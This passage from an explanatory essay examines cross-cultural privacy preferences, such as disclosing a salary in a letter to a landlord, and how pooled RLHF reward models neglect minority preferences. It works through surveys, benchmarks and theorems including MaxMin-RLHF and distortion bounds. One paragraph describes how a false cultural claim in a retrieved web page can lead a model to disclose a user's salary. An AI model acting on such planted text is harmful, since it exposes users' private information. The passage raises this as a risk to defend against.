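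Personal wishes can be more specific than either law or custom. In a separate survey of 2,033 employees at the same bank, 65% said they would be better off if the bank published average pay for each position, but only 13% said so about a list of names and salaries. These employees mostly favoured pay transparency and opposed exposing individuals. The two views are consistent because an average gives people most of what they need to negotiate. Asking only whether they supported "pay transparency" would not have revealed this distinction.

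The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 is closer to the option that the bank's employees liked. It entitles workers to ask their employer for the average pay of people doing the same work, broken down by sex, but not for a particular colleague's salary. Member states had until June 2026 to write it into national law. According to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so by mid-September 2026. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had partly done so, and 13 countries were still working on bills or had sent them to parliament. European workers therefore have different rights to pay information, probably more because of legislative timetables than because of what people in each country want to keep private.

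A developer can easily give a reward model the relevant legal rule by putting it in the prompt. The rule determines which disclosures the assistant must make and which it may not make. In the landlord's letter, as in most everyday messages, disclosure is neither required nor forbidden. The user's wishes matter most in these cases, and the law is little help in guessing them.

### The price of a bank balance in six countries

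To compare countries properly, researchers have to ask people in each one the same question. Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, did this in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Mexico and the United States. They asked about bank balances and cash withdrawals, among other types of data, but not about salaries.

The target for the banking questions was 650 people in each country, recruited from an online panel. Each person made ten choices between hypothetical offers from their bank. Each offer specified a monthly payment to the customer, whether the bank could send them ads by text message, whether it could share their balance, and whether it could share the size and frequency of their cash withdrawals. Sharing meant passing the information to any company or individual that paid for it.

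The researchers then fitted a scoring formula to each country's choices separately. An offer's score is a weighted sum of its features, and people are more likely to choose an offer with a higher score. With only two offers, the formula would be the same as the Bradley–Terry model, so fitting it was much like training a very simple reward model on each country's pooled answers. The weights also give a price for privacy. If keeping the balance private adds 1 to an offer's score and each extra dollar a month adds 0.2, a bank would have to pay $5 a month to make up for sharing the balance.

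The table shows these prices in US dollars per month, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. The last column shows the highest payment that appeared in each country's survey, converted in the same way.

| Country | To share bank balance | To share cash withdrawals | Highest payment offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $15.43 | $13.42 | $5.52 |
| Brazil | $9.96 | $4.88 | $7.69 |
| Colombia | $9.09 | $6.72 | $9.51 |
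| Mexico | $6.10 | $3.12 | $9.13 |
| Argentina | $5.08 | $3.66 | $7.11 |
| United States | $4.99 | $3.03 | $4.25 |

The survey is better evidence that Germans are unusually protective of their bank data than that they demand three times as much as Americans to share a bank balance. The German figure is almost three times the highest payment that any German saw. It relies on the assumption that each extra euro counts as much as the one before, well beyond the range in which the researchers tested it. If most Germans rejected sharing at every payment on offer, their choices would reveal little about whether $10 or $30 would have persuaded them.

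Adjusting for the cost of living doesn't account for differences in income. Nine dollars a month is a larger part of a typical budget in Colombia than in Germany, so a ranking by share of income could look quite different. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody received a payment or gave up any data.

How the countries rank depends on the type of data. In the smartphone survey, Colombians required $12.90 a month to share their fingerprint, compared with $5.86 for Germans. In the journal version of the study, Prince and Wallsten (2022) conclude that Germans value privacy more than Americans and Latin Americans do. That is true on average, but in the earlier version they attribute the difference largely to financial data. Calling Germans private has some of the same weakness as Westin's label "fundamentalist", because it turns attitudes to particular disclosures into a general trait.

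People in different countries agreed more about which data matters most. In all six countries, they wanted more money for sharing their balance than their withdrawals, and least for receiving ads. Latin Americans even seemed to like some ads. Colombians would have paid about $3.40 a month to get them from their bank. A single reward model could represent a shared ordering like this reasonably well, even if it got the size of the differences wrong for some countries.

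Women put a higher price on privacy than men did for every type of data in every country. At the Southeast Asian bank, however, women were no more reluctant than men to reveal their salaries. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why, but women may be more cautious than men about unknown buyers but not about colleagues. If so, a group reward learned from preferences about one kind of recipient would mislead an assistant writing to the other.

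### Disagreement inside each country

Prince and Wallsten also estimated how much people in the same country differ. In their analysis, the weights people place on each type of data follow a bell curve, and they report the standard deviation of those weights divided by the average. For bank balances, this ratio is 0.80 in Germany and between 1.41 and 1.91 in the other five countries. Relative to how much they care, Germans are therefore more alike than people in the other countries, where an individual's typical difference from the average is larger than the average itself.

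Multiplying these ratios by the prices in the table allows a rough comparison of the variation within and between countries. The standard deviation is about $7 in the United States and $12 in Germany, and the two countries' averages are about $10 apart, the widest gap among the six. A randomly chosen German would want more money for sharing a bank balance than a randomly chosen American about 77% of the time. With all six countries weighted equally, differences between national averages make up about 8% of the total variance, and the rest is between people in the same country.

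The 8% is approximate because this calculation combines averages from one statistical model with ratios from another. Some of the apparent disagreement within countries may also come from people who answered carelessly. The bell curve always puts some people below zero, which here implies that about 11% of Germans and 25% of Americans would want their bank to sell their balance even without payment. A few such people may exist, since some bank employees would pay to reveal their salaries, but the model would predict them even if there were none.

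The choice of countries matters too. Four of the six are in Latin America, and a sample that included Norway or countries in Asia might show larger national differences. On the other hand, Germany's number accounts for most of the variation between countries and is the least certain in the table.

None of these studies compares answers from people in two countries about the same salary going to the same recipient. The six-country survey comes closest, but someone who would refuse to sell their balance to strangers at any price could still willingly put their salary in a letter to a landlord. Researchers could make the comparison directly by repeating the email experiment at similar companies in several countries, or by asking tenants in each country to choose between the two drafts of the letter.

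## Using a person's country to predict their privacy preferences

An assistant can usually infer its user's country from the phone's region setting or the address on a letter. A developer could easily use country as u in a user-conditioned reward, r(x, y, u), without asking the user anything. This would help if people in the same country mostly had the same privacy preferences. The developer would also need a source for those preferences, either annotators in that country or what the underlying language model has already learned about it.

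### What country adds to other information

For *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (2017), Li, Kobsa and colleagues surveyed 9,625 adults in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read six descriptions of data collection, drawn at random from 192, and judged each one acceptable or unacceptable. Each description specified who would collect the data, what they would collect and how, what they would do with it, and what the person would gain.

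The researchers then trained decision trees, which predict an answer by repeatedly splitting the data, and tested them on answers left out of training. The table shows the share of these answers the trees predicted correctly. For the last column, the trees used the country's scores on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, instead of its name.

| Information about the person and scenario | Without country | With country | With Hofstede's scores |
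|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 74.5% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Context | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| Privacy and technology attitudes | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| All of these | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

Adding country to a tree that already has the other information produces about two more correct predictions per thousand. Nothing else in the table adds much either. The demographics-only tree scores the same as always predicting the more common answer, and the best tree scores only 2.3 percentage points higher.

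Accuracy can also miss large differences between countries. If 40% of people in one country accept a request and 10% in another do, the best guess is refusal in both, so knowing the country doesn't improve accuracy. A reward model could still use the difference, because the Bradley–Terry model fits probabilities. Information gain does reflect such differences, and by that measure country is almost as informative as the strongest contextual predictor, which combines the type of data with how the collector gets it. But country removes only about 5% of the uncertainty about an answer. The rest comes from differences between scenarios and between people.

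Li and colleagues conclude that Hofstede's scores predict privacy preferences better than country does. But everyone in a country gets the same scores, so the scores can't contain any information that the country's name doesn't. They probably did better because decision trees can split numbers more efficiently than names. A single split on individualism separates China and India from the other six countries, while a split on country names may divide the data into eight small groups. In logistic regression, which doesn't have this problem, adding either country or Hofstede's scores raised accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8%. With two other algorithms, adding country made predictions worse, perhaps because they overfitted.

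The study offers better evidence that country predicts how context affects people's privacy preferences. When the purpose changes from "as I agreed" to making decisions autonomously for the user, the odds that an American accepts the data collection fall by 89%, compared with 51% for someone in China. A benefit to the community raises the odds by 24% in the United States and 128% in China. These figures come from a regression on individualism scores across eight countries, so a particular country may differ from the fitted trend. Still, a reward model that only learned to be stricter overall for Americans would miss this pattern.

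The same attitude can predict opposite preferences in different countries. People who assign companies and governments more responsibility for handling personal data properly are more likely to accept data collection in the United States, but less likely to accept it in China. The relationship may really differ between the two countries, or people in each may understand the survey questions differently.

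### Whether questionnaires measure the same thing

A privacy scale combines answers to several questions into one score. Researchers can compare countries on that score only if people with the same level of concern answer in roughly the same way wherever they live. This condition, called measurement invariance, can fail even when the translation is perfect. For instance, using a false name online might indicate worry about companies in one country and about relatives in another.

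*When Scales Fail to Measure Up* (Farzand, Farooq et al., 2025) tested an existing scale of privacy-protective behaviour on a representative sample of 8,140 people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The questions did not group together as they had in the original research, and the scale had low reliability and validity. If a developer used its scores as u, the reward model's input would be partly noise, with more noise for some users than for others.

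Psychologists disagree about how strictly to test for measurement invariance, meaning whether a scale works the same way in different groups. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that these tests are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. Even if that is right, a developer would need some evidence that a score predicts what people in each country want. Li and colleagues used professional translators and tried out the questions in every country, but they report no test of whether their attitude scales work the same way in each one. Their main outcome is less vulnerable to this problem because it is a yes-or-no answer about a specific disclosure.

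Small samples also make it harder to predict people's privacy preferences from their country. *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Privacy Calculus* (Trepte et al., 2017) surveyed social network users in five countries to test whether people weigh the risks of disclosure against its benefits. It found support for this idea, but only 89 respondents were from the Netherlands and 67 from the United Kingdom. A percentage estimated from 67 people has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is too wide to set a national default.

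General theories of culture haven't reliably predicted how privacy preferences differ between countries. Li and colleagues cite one study that found more concern about privacy in individualist countries and another that found less. *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit* (Gerdon, 2024) compared Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom and found no consistent relationship between a country's individualism and how much control people wanted over their data.

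### What language models know about 90 societies

If surveys of privacy are this patchy, a developer might rely on what the language model already knows about each country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested that knowledge against the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models were given the name of a society and one of these 150 scenarios, and asked for the average rating that people there would give.

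| Model | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of measured differences | Correlation with survey, across societies | Correlation with survey, across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the models are good at ranking behaviours within a society. For example, they rate laughing as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. They are much worse at predicting which societies are stricter about a given behaviour, and they estimate the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Random error in the survey explains only a little of this. Correcting for it raises the estimated differences to 47–54% of the measured ones, and correcting for noise in both the survey and the models'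 answers raises the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Although the models underestimate the differences between societies, telling them to exaggerate would probably make their predictions worse. To minimise squared error, the spread of a forecaster's estimates should equal the true spread multiplied by the correlation between estimates and truth. GPT-5's correlation is 0.27, so its predicted differences should be about 27% as large as the measured ones, but they are already 49% as large. The other three models' differences are also larger than their correlations justify. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over all the scenarios, but it suggests that the models mainly need to learn which societies differ. Larger differences in the wrong places would only strengthen stereotypes.

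Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey ratings at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in these behaviours, giving the models more to learn from. The estimates were somewhat more accurate for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

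None of the 150 scenarios involves disclosing private information. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which reports the human survey, lists all the behaviours, and only bargaining relates to money. GPT-5's correlation for bargaining was 0.12. Models might predict norms about discussing salaries more accurately, because people write about how different countries treat talk of money, but discretion about pay could also be an ordinary custom that few people describe.

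Prompting in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. The models had understated the size of the differences between societies, and local-language prompts closed 22% to 69% of that gap. Some of the added variation was probably spurious. In a test that paired each of four societies with each of four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models recovered the differences between those two countries in either language.

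The researchers also tried leaving the society out of the prompt. Three of the models then gave ratings closest to the ones they had given for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But the ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey, so when no country is named, the models seem to default to their own predictions of how Americans would answer.

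The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students only raised the correlation between its predictions and students' answers from 0.28 to 0.30, so the large share of students probably explains little of the weak correlation. Newer, stronger models may do better.

### When the prompt contains a false claim about a culture

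A developer could also look up a country's norms and put them in the prompt. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use such information. Its dataset, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios based on published profiles of 75 countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the country's profile, the host should put it aside and open it later.

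The researchers asked three fairly small open-weight models for advice, sometimes adding the country, the true norm or its opposite. The table shows the percentage of answers that two other language models judged to fit the country's profile.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
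| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Accurate information about a norm improves the models' answers a lot, but a false claim makes them worse than no information about the country would. The models often contained the right information but answered according to the false claim. Blocking Llama from using the false norm as it wrote its answer raised the share of fitting answers from 18% to 58%, about the same as when it is given only the country. Gemma showed the same recovery.

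This makes web pages and other retrieved text a privacy risk. If an assistant finds an article claiming that people in some country discuss their salaries freely, it may disclose its user's salary because of that sentence. Training on examples with false norms raised the share of fitting answers in such cases to between 85% and 93%, including for countries left out of the training.

That training could also make the model doubt users who accurately describe their own communities. For example, a user might say that people in their community never tell landlords what they earn. This may be true of a minority within the country, yet it looks much like the false norms that the model has learned to resist. An assistant should be sceptical of a stranger's article about a culture, but much less sceptical of users describing their own lives.

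### Treating countries alike and treating compatriots alike

An assistant can go wrong by treating all countries alike, for example by writing every letter to a landlord as if both people lived in the United States. The models' American default and their underestimates of cultural differences both make this mistake more likely. How much it matters depends on the size of the real differences. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), which covers the human survey, emphasises that societies have much more in common than separates them. For behaviours on which societies agree, a single standard works almost as well as separate ones.

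The other error is treating everyone in a country alike. An assistant might read that Germans are protective of their bank data and leave a German tenant's salary out of the letter, although this tenant would happily include it. This is stereotyping, even if the claim about Germans is true on average. Germans and Americans differed the most in the six-country survey of bank customers, yet if an assistant compared one German with one American and always assumed the German was more private, it would be wrong for nearly one pair in four.

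National origin is also a weak proxy for culture because it ignores diasporas, expatriates and mixed populations (Ur and Wang, *A Cross-Cultural Framework for Protecting User Privacy in Online Social Media*). Farooq et al. (2024), in *Exploring social media privacy concerns*, found that concerns within Middle Eastern and North African countries differed by gender, age, education and whether a person was a national or an expatriate. A phone's region setting can't capture that last difference, such as between a Qatari citizen and a foreign worker in Doha.

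Better data about countries can reduce the first error but not the second. It may make stereotyping worse by making the assistant more confident in the average. Benchmarks like CultureLens wouldn't reveal this, because they score answers against a country's profile and their scenarios don't include a user whose preferences differ from it. Arif and colleagues treat the profiles as cultural preferences and note that people within a country vary.

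An assistant can sensibly use a person's country to make a first guess, then revise it using evidence about that person. Suppose that 70% of tenants in a country want their salary left out of a letter to a landlord, so the assistant starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of omitting it. It then finds that this user volunteered their income to a previous landlord. If tenants who are happy to share their salary do this four times as often as tenants who aren't, the odds become 7 to 12, or a 37% chance that the user wants the salary left out. In a country where the initial figure is 50%, the chance would be 20%. The assistant would include the salary in both cases, so after one relevant decision by the user, the difference between the two countries no longer affects the letter.

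## A worked example: pooling two groups that disagree about sharing a salary

A developer can pool many people's choices and train an assistant on the result even if the assistant knows nothing useful about its user. An invented example makes the effect of pooling on a minority easy to calculate. It reuses the letter to the landlord, but now response A states the user's salary and response B withholds it.

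Suppose that 80% of people prefer to withhold the salary and choose B with probability 0.9. The other 20% prefer to state it and choose A with probability 0.9. The remaining choices in each group are slips, such as misreading a draft. Annotators judge the letters as if they were the tenant, and the records don't show who made which choice. The overall chance that an annotator chooses B is:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

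The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a gap between the two scores:

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05

Suppose the starting model writes each letter half the time and the penalty weight β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(gap/0.2), which is 0.74/0.26 raised to the fifth power, or about 187. The trained assistant therefore withholds the salary in about 99.5% of its letters. The minority, a fifth of the population, get the letter they prefer only about 0.5% of the time.

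The same numbers would be more worrying with the groups reversed, because users can't take back a salary once a letter has disclosed it. If 80% wanted the salary stated, the assistant would state it in 99.5% of letters, including nearly all of those it wrote for the 20% who wanted to keep it private.

### A mild preference, then a uniform habit

The minority loses out at two stages, the first of which is reward learning. Fitted to each group alone, the reward would have a gap of 2.20, favouring withholding for the majority and stating for the minority. The pooled gap of 1.05 is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority. A population in which everyone mildly prefers to withhold would produce exactly the same gap.

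According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems keep only the majority vote on each comparison, which discards even more information. If five annotators judged each pair of letters, the majority would choose B about 89% of the time instead of 74%. The gap would grow to 2.05, and the assistant would state the salary in about one letter in 28,000.

The second loss happens in policy training, which turns a 74% preference into 99.5% of letters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the population's choices perfectly. In their simplest case, 51% of annotators prefer one response, and training without any penalty produces an assistant that always gives that response. Kim, Zhang and colleagues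 (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if a few annotators changed their minds, the assistant could then switch from always giving one response to always giving the other. The same happens in Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF that looks for a policy no rival policy can beat in pairwise comparisons.

The table shows how often the assistant states the salary for different minority shares and penalty weights. The starting model still writes each letter half the time.

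| Minority share | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 18% | 4.6% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.05 | 26% | 11% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 34% | 21% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 42% | 34% | 17% | 3.8% |
| 49% | 0.03 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 42% |

A penalty protects a minority of 49% quite well, but a minority of 20% much less. A developer would have to lower β to about 0.007 to push the 49% minority's preferred letter below 1%, so the all-or-nothing results for near-ties apply only when the penalty is very weak or absent.

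With β = 1, the assistant writes each letter as often as the pooled annotators choose it, but only if the starting model writes both letters equally often. If the starting model stated the salary in 90% of letters, training with β = 0.2 would reduce that to 4.6%, rather than the 0.5% reached from an equal start, because the penalty keeps the assistant close to the starting model. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the assistant match the pooled choices whatever the starting model does.

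The example's 99.5% is plausible. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion on a question.

### The MaxMin-RLHF impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a more general version of the minority's loss. They compare an assistant trained on the pooled reward with one trained on a single group's reward. Both are scored by that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the alignment gap is how much lower the pooled assistant scores. The theorem gives a minimum for this gap. The minimum is above zero if the group's preferences are distinctive enough, and it rises as the group's share of the population falls.

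The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate Bradley–Terry model for each group's choices. It also assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that each response's score is a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. The features must vary enough for different weights to produce different scores, and the trained policy must give every response at least some minimum probability.

The argument has three steps:

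1. Pooled training fits the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. This average differs from a group's own probabilities by at least ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive it is. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. In the salary example it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the pooled probability misses the minority's by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the majority's by only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
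2. Choice probabilities change only gradually as the reward's weights change. A difference in probabilities therefore requires a difference in weights, so the pooled weights must be some distance from the group's own.
3. Different rewards lead to different best policies. The training objective curves downwards around its maximum, so a policy that is best for the pooled reward must fall short by the group's reward. The shortfall is at least proportional to the square of the difference in weights.

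The theorem's final formula omits the square from the last step, so its exact constant is unreliable. The minimum is still above zero with the square restored.

With only two letters, the alignment gap is exactly β times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own best policy. For β = 0.2, the gap is 2.18 for the minority and 0.005 for the majority. The two letters differ by 2.20 in the minority's own reward, so the minority loses nearly all of that difference under the pooled assistant.

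The theorem covers only designs that give each response the same score for everyone. It doesn't rule out prompts that state the user's wishes, a reward that depends on the user, or the set of rewards that Chakraborty and colleagues themselves propose as a remedy. It also doesn't show that some other method would do better with the same information.

The researchers also tested for this problem by training GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated preferences about film reviews. In the data, 80% of the preferences favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the preference for brevity.

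In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups. One preferred answers an elementary school student could follow, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows how often a single reward model agreed with each group on test comparisons. The last column is calculated from these results, weighting each group by its size.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Average user |
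|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the average user is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, but accuracy for the minority falls from 70% to below 50%, which is worse than chance. A developer who checked only a privacy reward model's overall accuracy could miss this drop.

### Three letters and the Borda count

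With two letters, a pooled reward always gives the higher score to the one that annotators choose more often. With three or more, it can give the highest score to a letter that would lose a direct vote against one of the others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

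Training stops improving the fit when each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so its predicted win rate is also higher. The scores therefore rank the responses by their actual win rates.

As an invented example, suppose the assistant could write any of three letters. The first gives the user's exact salary, the second says only that their income covers the rent, and the third doesn't mention money. Sixty percent of people prefer them in that order. The other 40% like the second letter best and the first least. To keep the numbers simple, assume people always choose the letter they prefer.

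| Letter | Beats exact salary | Beats "covers the rent" | Beats no mention | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact salary | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| "Covers the rent" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| No mention | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The fitted model gives the middle letter the highest score and predicts that 58% of people choose it over the exact salary, when only 40% do. If the assistant starts out equally likely to write each letter and is trained with β = 0.2, it ends up writing the middle letter 82% of the time and the exact salary 18% of the time.

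This may well be a good compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group, and here nobody ranks the middle letter last. But the outcome also depends on which letters annotators compare, which has little to do with privacy. If they never saw the letter that leaves money out, the exact-salary letter would win by 60% to 40%. An exact-salary letter would also win narrowly if the developer's sample contained four slightly different wordings of it. The middle letter beats each wording only 40% of the time, so its Borda count would fall from 70% to 52%. Each wording would have 54%, assuming that annotators split evenly between near-identical letters. Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular problem for language models, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer.

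Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% majority pretended to like the middle letter least, its Borda count would fall to 40%, and the letter with the exact salary would win with 60%.

A pooled reward can also neglect people who care a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money. The employees at the Southeast Asian bank also differed in how much they cared. Some would have revealed their salary for less than $5, while others refused $125.

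Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices, even with unlimited data. They also show that pooling gets the order right if people's deviations from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. Deviations in salary preferences are unlikely to be independent, because someone who likes the exact-salary letter more than average will probably like the others less.

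You can't tell from pairwise choices how many people put each letter first, either. Suppose half of people rank the three letters from most to least revealing and half rank them in reverse. Every comparison would split 50–50, just as it would if all six rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population puts the middle letter first, while a third of people in the second do. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of ambiguity to show that no method can always match people's first choices exactly using pairwise data alone.

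### How much the average user can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the average harm to users. They assume that each response gives each user a utility between 0 and 1. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that a policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, and a distortion of 1 is perfect.

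Users choose between responses by a Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a sharpness s. If everyone in the 80/20 example gets a utility of 1 from their preferred letter and 0 from the other, then choosing the preferred letter 90% of the time implies s = ln 9, or about 2.2. Always withholding the salary gives an average utility of 0.80, and the trained assistant gives 0.797, a ratio of 1.004. Pooling barely reduces the average here, even though it gives the minority almost nothing.

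Pooling can lower average utility when the minority cares more. Suppose 10% of people strongly want their salary withheld, with a utility of 1 for withholding it and 0 for stating it. The other 90% slightly prefer to state it, with a utility of 0.09 for stating it and 0 for withholding it. With the same sharpness, the first group chooses to withhold 90% of the time and the second chooses to state 55% of the time. Overall, 50.4% of choices favour stating the salary, so training without a penalty produces an assistant that always states it. Average utility is then 0.081, compared with 0.1 if the assistant always withheld it.

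This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The strong group's preference is 11 times as large as the mild group's, but it moves their choices only about 8 times as far from 50%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when RLHF misses the best average outcome, it harms people whose preferences favour that outcome and benefits those with opposing preferences. In this example, nine people gain 0.09 each for every person who loses 1.

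Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = ln 9 this limit is about 1.37, so in the worst case users get about 27% less utility on average than they could. For s = 10, when people with the strongest preferences almost always choose the option they prefer, it is about 5. Recruiting more annotators doesn't lower the limit. Nash learning achieves it. Without a penalty, RLHF does somewhat worse, but its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or 1.89 for s = ln 9.

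With a penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. The proof's example can be adapted to an assistant choosing among three letters to a landlord. Most people love the letter that says their income covers the rent, but the starting model almost never writes it. They slightly like the letter that doesn't mention money and see no value in the one that attaches a bank statement. A tiny minority loves the bank statement letter. If nearly all comparisons include the popular letter, the majority rejects both of the others most of the time. The minority's choices can then raise the bank statement letter's score above that of the letter that doesn't mention money. The penalty keeps the assistant from moving to the popular letter, so it attaches the bank statement.

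This failure happens only if the letters that annotators compare differ greatly from the ones that the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when the two sets of letters match. A developer can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons between letters that the assistant is likely to send.

Using distortion also means assuming that strength of preference is comparable between people, which is hard to establish for privacy. A high average isn't always the right goal, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

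### The defence of pooling

An assistant that knows nothing about its user has to rely on some kind of average. In the 80/20 example, always withholding the salary gives 80% of people the letter they prefer, and no assistant without information about users can do better. Training with β = 0.2 achieves 79.7%. Training with β = 1 represents the minority more fairly in the overall mix of letters, but it gives only 64% of people the letter they prefer, because each user gets a letter more or less at random. Variety can be valuable when people ask for opinions or ideas, but it is less useful to a tenant who sends one letter.

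Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* how much information about users can help. When two equally common groups want opposite things, every policy that doesn't depend on the user has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that uses each user's group can achieve 1. But they prove that using information unrelated to people's preferences can't improve on the worst-case limit that Gölz and colleagues found. A developer who conditions a reward on Westin's types might therefore gain very little.

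Pooling also needs little data from each person. If 1,000 people each make one choice between the two letters, the developer can estimate the 74% to within about 3 percentage points. Learning one person's preferences takes several choices from that person, and the developer may still learn little about that person's preferences for other recipients or other kinds of data.

Pooling loses little where people agree. Halpern and colleagues report that pooling has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, and many privacy judgments are probably like this. Few tenants, for example, would want their medical records in a letter about rent. Brodkey and colleagues prove that under their own method, which builds on Nash learning, a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in the group has the same favourite response and the penalty allows the assistant to give it.

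Even when every annotator prefers one response to another, an ordinary reward model can score the other one higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen with a linear reward. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Developers can check for this by testing the reward on disclosures that everyone rejects.

The argument from the assistant's ignorance no longer applies once the assistant can ask the user. If users answered one question about sharing their salary as reliably as the annotators chose between letters, an assistant that followed their answers would write the preferred letter for 90% of people in each group. Answering takes some of the user's time, which adds up if the assistant asks about every disclosure.

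## PrivacyAlign: a reward trained on 599 people's privacy judgments

The last example used invented groups, but developers can now train a reward on real privacy judgments. In June 2026, Tamber and colleagues released PrivacyAlign, which they describe as the first study to train AI agents on human privacy preferences. Its dataset contains 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. PrivacyAlign is the best available example of an aggregated privacy reward in practice, but it leaves open how well such a reward serves people in the minority.

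### Earlier rewards and their lists

Two earlier projects used language models to list sensitive items, then trained assistants on those lists. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues had GPT-4 write roughly 700 tasks and list the information each task requires and the information the assistant should withhold. For booking an event, for example, the required list might contain the date and the number of guests, and the restricted list the user's medical history. Their method, CI-RL, computes the reward with a simple text search that raises the score for required items and lowers it for restricted ones.

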